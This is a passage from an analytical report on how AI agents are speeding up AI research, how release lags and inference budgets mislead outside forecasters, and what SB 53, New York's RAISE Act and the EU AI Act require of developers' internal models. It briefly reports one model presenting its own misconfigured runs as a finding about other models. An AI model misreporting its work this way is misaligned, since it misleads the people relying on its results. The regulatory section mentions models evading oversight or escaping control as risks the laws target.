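Ord leaves open whether language models can improve as much as AlphaGo Zero did. The rules of Go determine who has won, but most research questions have no such test. If a model is right 2% of the time and a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, 71% of the accepted answers would be wrong, so the developer would train the model mostly on mistakes. At a 20% success rate, only 17% would be wrong. Problems the model never solves add no correct examples, so progress can level off. The loop should therefore work best in mathematics and programming, where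 inference scaling also works best.

### How much research can agents do?

OpenAI has estimated how often its agents complete research tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person. The Rundown AI gives these success rates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Even at these rates, delegating can save time, and it can save more on longer tasks even though agents fail at them more often. Suppose a researcher takes half an hour to describe a task and check the result, and a failure wastes no additional time. Delegating a three-hour task with a 46% success rate then saves about 53 minutes on average, and delegating a six-hour task with a 35% success rate saves 96 minutes.

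The rise since March may overstate how much the agents improved, because OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If these were the only two types of task and monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of the total, overall success would rise from 36% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. Researchers get more done as they learn what to delegate, but that gain stops growing once they have found the suitable tasks.

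Humans also contributed to many of the successes OpenAI reported in September. OpenAI found that humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote. In OpenAI's later interviews, staff complained about agents' research judgement and credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights for pre-training GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out only about two months later.

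Anthropic instead measures the share of its research and development work that Claude leads, which it estimates rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure weights tasks by human working time. Claude itself provided some of the ratings behind the 26%. The figure also can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over.

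Agents do best when someone else has set a clear goal. With every release, Anthropic asks Claude to speed up code that trains a small AI model. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In another experiment, Claude agents investigated how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week closing 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

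### When a person is the better buy

Easy gains explain part of the 52-fold speed-up. In July 2026, METR tested agents on code that many people had already improved. The code came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. METR wanted to measure each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only on budgets smaller than that.

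METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that a 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 of human labour. It then ran several models, all starting from a record of about 86 seconds set in March. After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents' expenditure horizons were between zero and $3,000. A $3,000 horizon means the agent matched a person up to an improvement of about 1.2% and then fell behind. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR retested it, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real but modest gains.

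The agents fell behind because they could find no more improvements. A larger inference budget would probably not have helped much, since training experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The study didn't cover people working with agents, which is how developers do most of their research, and stronger models have come out since. But it is still good evidence against assuming that a developer can make more research progress simply by running more agents.

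### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The best evidence of faster overall progress comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free tokens. They examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

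METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks a doubling is likely on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI scores to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. METR's baseline begins only a month before that, so progress was already fast during the baseline, and the new speed-up comes on top of the earlier one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress in 2024 may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check, and the same could be true of the new speed-up.

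The result also depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analytical choices, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Unreleased models strengthen the case that the acceleration has lasted. From public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump, after which progress returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this argument fails once internal models are included. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

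METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI assistance alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, although it thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025. METR had no control group of researchers working without AI, so its estimate rests on judgement and on evidence that outsiders can't examine.

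METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether findings depended on it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are quite uncertain about how to combine it. Even full publication might therefore not settle what share of the acceleration comes from AI.

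### The threshold of two

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above twofold. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator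 implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models may have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the public evidence that the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. That basis is enough under the policy, but it doesn't confirm METR's measurement.

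### If half the work becomes free

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week writing code and the other half choosing experiments and interpreting results. If agents make the coding free and nothing speeds up the rest, the researcher can spend all 40 hours on the rest and finish twice as many projects. Even infinitely fast coding can't do better than that. In general, if a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, overall speed rises by a factor of

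1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If coding takes half of research time (f = 0.5), making it ten times as fast speeds up research by a factor of 1.8, and making it instantaneous speeds up research by a factor of 2. With f = 0.9, the limit is a factor of 10. The work that is hardest to automate therefore soon becomes the main limit on research speed.

Anthropic's code output does not fit the strict version of this model. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer from this how much AI had helped researchers, though some of his colleagues dispute his conclusions. If coding took half of an engineer's time and every project needed a fixed amount of other work, code output could at most double. An eightfold increase would require the other work to have taken at most an eighth of the time.

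So either the other work is also faster, or engineers now write code that they would previously have skipped. Some of the code is certainly extra, since Anthropic mentions exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It also warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it.

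By the same formula, the tasks Claude leads can't explain a doubling by themselves. If the 26% of work that Claude led in August took no human time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, people would also have to do the remaining 74% about one and a half times as fast as before, for example because Claude helps with work it doesn't lead.

### How much faster must researchers work?

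Doubling the speed of research labour is not enough to double the improvement in models, because researchers are only one input. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. Cotra calculates that if these used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If methods used to contribute two thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

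Better methods in turn require both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, with the speed of improvement proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). Without extra experiment compute, a two- to threefold speed-up would then require roughly four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed them up about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close to her figure.

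Other estimates are far apart. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from an AI safety research organisation, guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour would double progress. Anthropic thought that a doubling would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or roughly 40-fold. Much of this disagreement could come from how important experiments are. Suppose that methods must improve 2.5 times as fast, and that the speed of improvement is proportional to labour^α × compute^(1 − α), where α is the weight on labour:

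| Weight on labour (α) | Speed-up of labour needed |
|---|---|
| 2/3 | 4-fold |
| 1/2 | 6-fold |
| 1/3 | 16-fold |
| 1/4 | 39-fold |

Redwood Research's guess fits a weight a little above one half, and Anthropic's fits about one quarter. A fourfold gain in labour would therefore nearly double progress under Redwood's guess and add far less under Anthropic's.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research also doubted the estimate, because a fourfold gain in productivity would imply much faster progress than it thought likely.

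METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, from the company's February 2026 risk report. It thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is for people to judge such gains. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR still agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, but mainly because of other evidence.

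Not all of these criticisms imply slow progress. METR also faulted the February report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Later benchmark data also count against some of the sceptics. Mowshowitz notes that Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, below METR's 95% interval. The November assessment makes a substantial gain from AI more believable, but it doesn't show that the self-reported figures were accurate.

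### Can agents get around the shortage of chips?

Limited compute for experiments is probably the strongest remaining reason to expect limits on how much agents can speed up research. OpenAI expects that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. It ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026, but its supply of compute had also grown significantly, so agents don't account for the whole increase. Agents also use chips, and at some point running more agents leaves fewer chips for experiments.

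Better judgement could get more research out of the same chips. An agent that finds a bug before a large run starts saves the compute that run would have wasted, and one that picks better experiments learns more from each. Anthropic tested models' judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged the answers. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's did 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong, the results show improvement between models but don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

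Anthropic adds that great ideas are rare and that most progress comes from many small improvements, which agents are well suited to finding. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of potential bottlenecks. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if each gain in research speed more than offsets the growing difficulty of the next improvement, which a single measured doubling can't establish.

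### When the lead grows

The lead is roughly the release lag multiplied by the pace of improvement, so faster research widens it unless lags shrink in proportion. If progress became ten times as fast, a two-month lag would amount to 20 months of progress at the old pace.

Some parts of a release are hard to speed up. Agents can write and run safety tests, but outside evaluators still need time to interpret the results, and a phased release takes weeks by design. But competition gives developers a reason to release quickly, because holding a model back loses more sales when better models arrive faster.

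The two loops also affect customers differently. When a developer trains a model on answers that took a lot of compute to find, customers get much of the benefit as soon as the model goes on sale, without having to repeat the original search. Until then, the developer has both the better model and the large inference budget. With research agents, customers get the improved model, but the developer keeps the experimental results and its experience of using agents, both of which helped produce the model.

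Exclusive access to a model adds less to this loop than the total speed-up suggests, because released models also help with research. Suppose a developer would work at 1.7 times its old pace with the best public model and 1.9 times its old pace with its own. Over a two-month lag, exclusive access adds progress that would have taken 0.4 months at the old pace (2 × 0.2). That is small for one model, but the gains add up if the developer stays ahead for model after model and its rivals can't do the same.

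A model could become worth more for AI research than as a product. A developer short of chips would then gain more by running the model for its own staff than by selling access to it. Even after the developer releases the model, restrictions like Fable 5's on helping to build cutting-edge AI could deny outside researchers much of the help that the developer's own researchers get.

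## How far do public data mislead outside forecasters?

Forecasters usually plot the scores of models that outsiders can test by launch date. If developers are months ahead of those models, every point on the chart is dated months too late. How much this distorts a forecast depends mainly on whether the delay stays the same.

### What the public measures contain

Epoch AI's table of ECI scores up to December 2025 dates each model by when the public first saw it. It puts o3 at 16 April 2025, although OpenAI had a preview by December 2024. Almost all the recent entries are released models. Most entries labelled "Unreleased" date from 2021 and 2022, when companies still published papers about leading models they did not offer, such as DeepMind's Gopher and Google's PaLM. Benjamin Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview had no official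 Epoch score in the spring of 2026, so outsiders estimated one from Anthropic's own figures.

The table also lists the setting that Epoch AI used, such as "high" effort or a reasoning limit of 32,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5. At Fable 5.2's list price, 32,000 output tokens cost $1.28. A test with many steps costs more, but customers can still buy these settings, which are far below the 1,024 attempts per puzzle that OpenAI gave the o3 preview. More expensive versions of a model have their own entries. The o3-pro version, which uses more compute per answer, scored 2 points above o3, and GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 points above GPT-5. Both gaps are within the margins of error, and neither shows how a hundredfold budget would affect scores.

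A single score can also hide differences between fields. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. A forecaster who used the overall score to study AI research automation, which depends heavily on software, would have picked the wrong leader.

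The index's method also changes. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that on 4 November 2026 the index moved to a Bayesian model, a statistical method that gives better-justified margins of error. A week later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, above the trend that reasoning models had followed before Astra. Some of the eight-point difference between that score and Astra's 166 may come from the new method.

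METR's time horizons have much wider margins of error. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays programmers to do each task and times them to measure its length. It estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours and the model solved some of the hardest, so the test had few tasks that could show the limit of its ability. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that one task more or less could move the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

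The horizon has been doubling every six or seven months. At that pace, going from 5 hours to 66 takes about two years, so the uncertainty about this one model was many times larger than a two-month release lag. Harder tasks would reduce the uncertainty, but METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

A time horizon also describes a model in one setup with a limited number of tokens. A developer that uses more tokens on each task could get a longer horizon from the same weights.

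### A constant delay and a growing one

Suppose that a developer's internal capability rises steadily and the public always gets each improvement two months later. Public scores then rise exactly as fast as internal ones, so a forecaster who relies on them gets the pace of progress right but underestimates the current level. With a constant delay of six months, the forecaster would underestimate the level by three times as much and still get the pace right.

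The pace goes wrong when the delay changes. Over any period,

internal progress visible to the public = length of the period − increase in the lag.

If the lag grows from two months to six within a year, the public sees 12 − 4 = 8 months of internal progress in twelve, and understates the pace by a third. With an internal pace of 14 ECI points a year, roughly the recent public trend, the possibilities are:

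| Lag at start of year | Lag at end of year | Internal progress the public sees | Rise in public score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 12 months | 14 points |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 14 points |
| 2 months | 6 months | 8 months | 9.3 points |
| 6 months | 2 months | 16 months | 18.7 points |

A shrinking lag makes public progress appear to accelerate even though progress inside the company has not sped up. Extending a distorted trend makes the error worse. A forecaster who saw public scores rise 9.3 points in a year when the lag grew by four months would predict a rise of 18.7 points over the next two years. If the lag then stayed at six months, scores would actually rise by 28 points, so a four-month change in the lag would leave the forecast eight months behind.

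Such an error can't last indefinitely. The lag would have to grow from two months to 14 to hide a third of each year's progress for three years, and OpenAI's frequent releases make even a routine six-month lag unlikely. At Anthropic, including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up only from about 1.7 to 1.9, and some of that difference may reflect the later date.

Inference budgets could distort outsiders' estimates of the pace of progress more. If a developer's largest runs always cost 100 times what customers spend, outsiders misjudge only the level of capability. But if that multiple rises tenfold in a year, the developer's lead grows by about 11 months (using the earlier conversion from budgets into time) on tasks where extra inference helps, and no public index would show the change.

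The estimated pace of progress depends on which date is used, even for a single model. If Mythos Preview brought six months of progress in two, that was three times the usual pace. Todd noted that counting another month for full release would reduce this to twice the usual pace. But the public waited until 9 June for Fable 5, which had about the same estimated ECI score. Measured to that date, the six months of progress took four, which is 1.5 times the usual pace.

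### How the forecasts fared

In October 2026, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were also too slow. Todd includes his own forecasts, some of which he made for a forecasting panel in August 2025:

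| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
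| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

On the first two tests, Todd had been more optimistic than most, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. He did better on the time horizon, predicting 6 hours by the end of 2026. He may have been too optimistic about revenue; his median forecast for frontier companies was $225 billion by the end of that year. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output yet.

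Company leaders were the main group to overestimate the pace of progress, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. That error of up to a year is small compared with the researchers' 28-year error on mathematics.

Outside forecasters look more accurate in other assessments. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in an earlier survey, forecasters' combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Those predictions covered one year. Many of Todd's ran to the end of 2026, so an error in the growth rate had more time to compound in those.

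### Did company leaders know something?

Company leaders' access to unreleased models is not enough to explain their better forecasting record. Most of the outcomes in Todd's table come from released models, and seeing those models early gives a head start only as long as the release lag. Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but they were at 94% by September 2026. A head start of two or even six months cannot account for an error of more than three years. The model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem began training only on 28 August 2026, so nobody could have based a 2024 forecast on it.

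Leaders do know how much their company plans to spend and whether early experiments look promising. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster trend would continue, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. A company already training its next reasoning models had better evidence on that question.

But Todd corrected the mistake by the end of 2025 without joining a lab, and his later forecasts were more accurate. He also stopped projecting low benchmark scores by adding percentage points. When capability rises steadily, a low score tends to multiply, so a move from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who reads the first move as a gain of two percentage points will expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12%.

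Some outsiders also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. Both worked outside the AI companies when they wrote the scenario, though Kokotajlo had previously been at OpenAI. So a forecaster without access to unreleased models can be as bullish as a chief executive. Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

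Leaders also have commercial reasons to be optimistic. If they always predict rapid progress, they will look well informed whenever progress is rapid. They also control some of the outcomes, since they decide how much to spend and when to release a model. Their measured accuracy also depends heavily on which statements are scored. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous site that tracks the most prominent predictions, counted one success among the five it had settled by August. The misses included predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic about AI writing 90% of code and by Sam Altman of OpenAI about agents joining the workforce in 2025. The site grades predictions as hits or misses, so one that comes true a few months late counts the same as one that never does, whereas Todd's rule gives credit for being close.

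Expertise in a field doesn't guarantee better forecasts either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions in a 2022 tournament on risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The difference between the two groups on AI since then is probably due more to how far each trusted the recent trend than to secret information.

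A cleaner test would have employees with access to unreleased models and equally bullish outsiders forecast the same benchmarks on the same day. If the employees' forecasts were more accurate only for the next few months, they probably knew about the next model. A longer-lasting advantage would suggest they knew about things like research methods or spending plans.

### When public data are good enough

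A hidden lead of a few months hardly matters for many forecasts. An employer forecasting when AI will change office work needs to know what released models can do and how quickly organisations adopt them. In late 2026, even the best public models were less impressive at office work than their benchmark scores suggested.

In November, Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. In an earlier round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) used the criteria that would apply to a human colleague's work. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. The work on every task would still have needed revision or gone back to its author.

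The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a graphic it was asked to design in Epoch AI's style. But the researchers had removed one task, basic chart-making, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

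The test covers one small research organisation, but results on paid freelance work are similar. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compared agents' work with that of paid professionals on projects such as architecture, animation and web design. The best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% when the benchmark came out to 15.8% with Fable 5. Part of the rise may come from better supporting software, which the Center introduced along with the newer models. If so, the earlier figure understated what customers could already have done.

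Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects on society more than capability will. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But a model that proposes better drugs does not by itself shorten clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. If a change takes ten years, learning about a model six months late makes little difference to the forecast.

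They also see a "growing chasm" between easily checked tasks and open-ended ones. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents produced in their first tests of open-ended research. Most benchmarks measure checkable tasks, so a hidden lead on benchmarks could be much smaller in open-ended work.

The argument is weakest where a developer can act without waiting for customers. Mythos Preview was available only to a restricted group when its attack led HAWK's designers to withdraw their scheme. An unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in the break-in at Hugging Face. The same concern applies to automating AI research, where the developer is also the user. Kapoor and colleagues want regular tests of open-ended research to give early warning of this. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, but that is already partly untrue for hacking and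 biology.

### Signals an outsider can use

Announced results are the easiest signal to find. In August 2026, about a month before the public could use Astra, AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face* reported that the model had solved ten open problems. Such announcements can overstate what a model does routinely, because developers choose which successes to publish. They can also credit the model with work done by the system around it. On 7 November, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported that an outside group's research system had proved an 18-year-old quantum conjecture using an unreleased Anthropic model. The headline alone doesn't separate the model's contribution from the system's. If the model was Fable 5.2, which came out two days later, the news gave forecasters hardly any notice.

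An announcement is more useful when it includes figures for time or cost. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. The gain evidently didn't come from letting the model work longer. But OpenAI chose the test, and the times come from simulations.

Company filings are more carefully worded because investors can sue over misleading statements. But a carefully worded statement can still depend on forecasts. Anthropic's November statement that it had met its threshold for accelerated research was based partly on what it expected of future models.

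Spending is another clue, but it combines training, internal use and service to customers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Counting chips, by contrast, can understate growth in inference capacity. Epoch AI also found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips are better suited to inference.

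Evaluators who test a model before release can report on something the public has not seen, and they have no product to sell. But they may get only an early version, a few days of access, or permission to publish part of what they learned. Their results also often appear too late to help forecasters. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and ran more than 20 billion tokens through it, but published its verdict only on launch day. *Two Labs Crossed the Same Line and Gated the Same Half* (Linford, 2026) covered OpenAI's confirmation that Astra had reached its critical level of hacking ability on 2 September, one day before the first outside organisations got the model.

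Outsiders can also spend heavily on models they already have. By the earlier conversion, a run at ten times the usual budget roughly previews what the usual budget will achieve about 11 months later. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions two open problems in theoretical physics that the public model solved. With models whose weights are public, outsiders can run tests that a developer's safeguards might block. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch AI had one such model, GLM 5.3, study security fixes that had not yet reached users and build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

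A success in such a run shows that developers can do at least as much, since they can run the same model or a better one. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may be too weak, the budget too small or the setup broken, as it was when GPT-6 Astra incorrectly treated its own token limit as a finding about other models.

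## What do laws and regulators see of internal use?

Under the main rules as of December 2026, regulators learn little about models that a developer never releases, and almost nothing about those models' inference budgets, even though regulators can demand information that forecasters have to guess at.

| Rule | Start date | Does it reach a model that is never released? | Regular reports | Does the inference budget matter? |
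|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Yes | Risk summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Yes, if the developer builds or runs it at least partly in New York | Risk summary to an office in the Department of Financial Services, normally every three months | No |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models | Possibly | Safety framework, plus a detailed report for models on the market | Yes, under the code |
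| US executive order | 2 June 2026 | Only if the developer volunteers it | None | The order does not mention it |

### California and New York

SB 53 was the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

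Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party. By then it must have published a report on the model, including summaries of its risk assessments. A model that stays inside the company never triggers this report, and neither does lending it to outsiders mainly for testing. Three other duties do cover internal use:

- The developer's published safety framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
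- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk.
- It must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A summary could therefore leave out that an unreleased model was five months ahead of any model on sale, or that it had doubled the speed of research, if the developer saw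 no catastrophic risk in either.

The public doesn't see the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on incidents without naming companies, but SB 53 doesn't require a similar report on internal use. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about the cost of the inference 420 researchers would use in a day at OpenAI's October median.

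New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows SB 53 almost word for word on internal use but is stricter on timing. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and summaries are due every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule. Each repeat violation can cost up to $3 million.

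Large developers must also file a disclosure statement in New York and renew it at least every two years. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, but not its models. The state office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could probably ask for figures on inference compute without a new law.

### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Kwon and Casper examine the definitions that determine whether these duties apply to an unreleased model. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but its duties for the underlying models begin when a developer places a model on the market. According to Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

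Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models in regular internal use, because staff normally use them with tools and connections to company infrastructure. But the same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that its research fits this exemption, and a regulator could respond that a model that writes much of the code for the next product is essential to that product.

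The Act also exempts AI that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper read this as covering experiments such as training a deliberately deceptive model to study deception, but not using AI to speed up work on commercial models. A separate provision exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service.

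The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply, is the only one of these rules that mentions inference compute. Signatories must re-evaluate a model when its training compute, inference compute or access to tools crosses certain thresholds. They must also update their detailed Model Report if the model's capabilities change materially, and the code lists increased inference compute as one example of what could cause such a change.

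Developers owe EU regulators a Model Report only when they place a model on the market. For purely internal systems, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the developer's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. If regulators treated internal use as placing a model on the market, as Recital 97 may allow, the developer would also owe them a Model Report. Much of what the EU can learn about internal inference budgets therefore depends on how regulators interpret that recital.

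### The US federal framework

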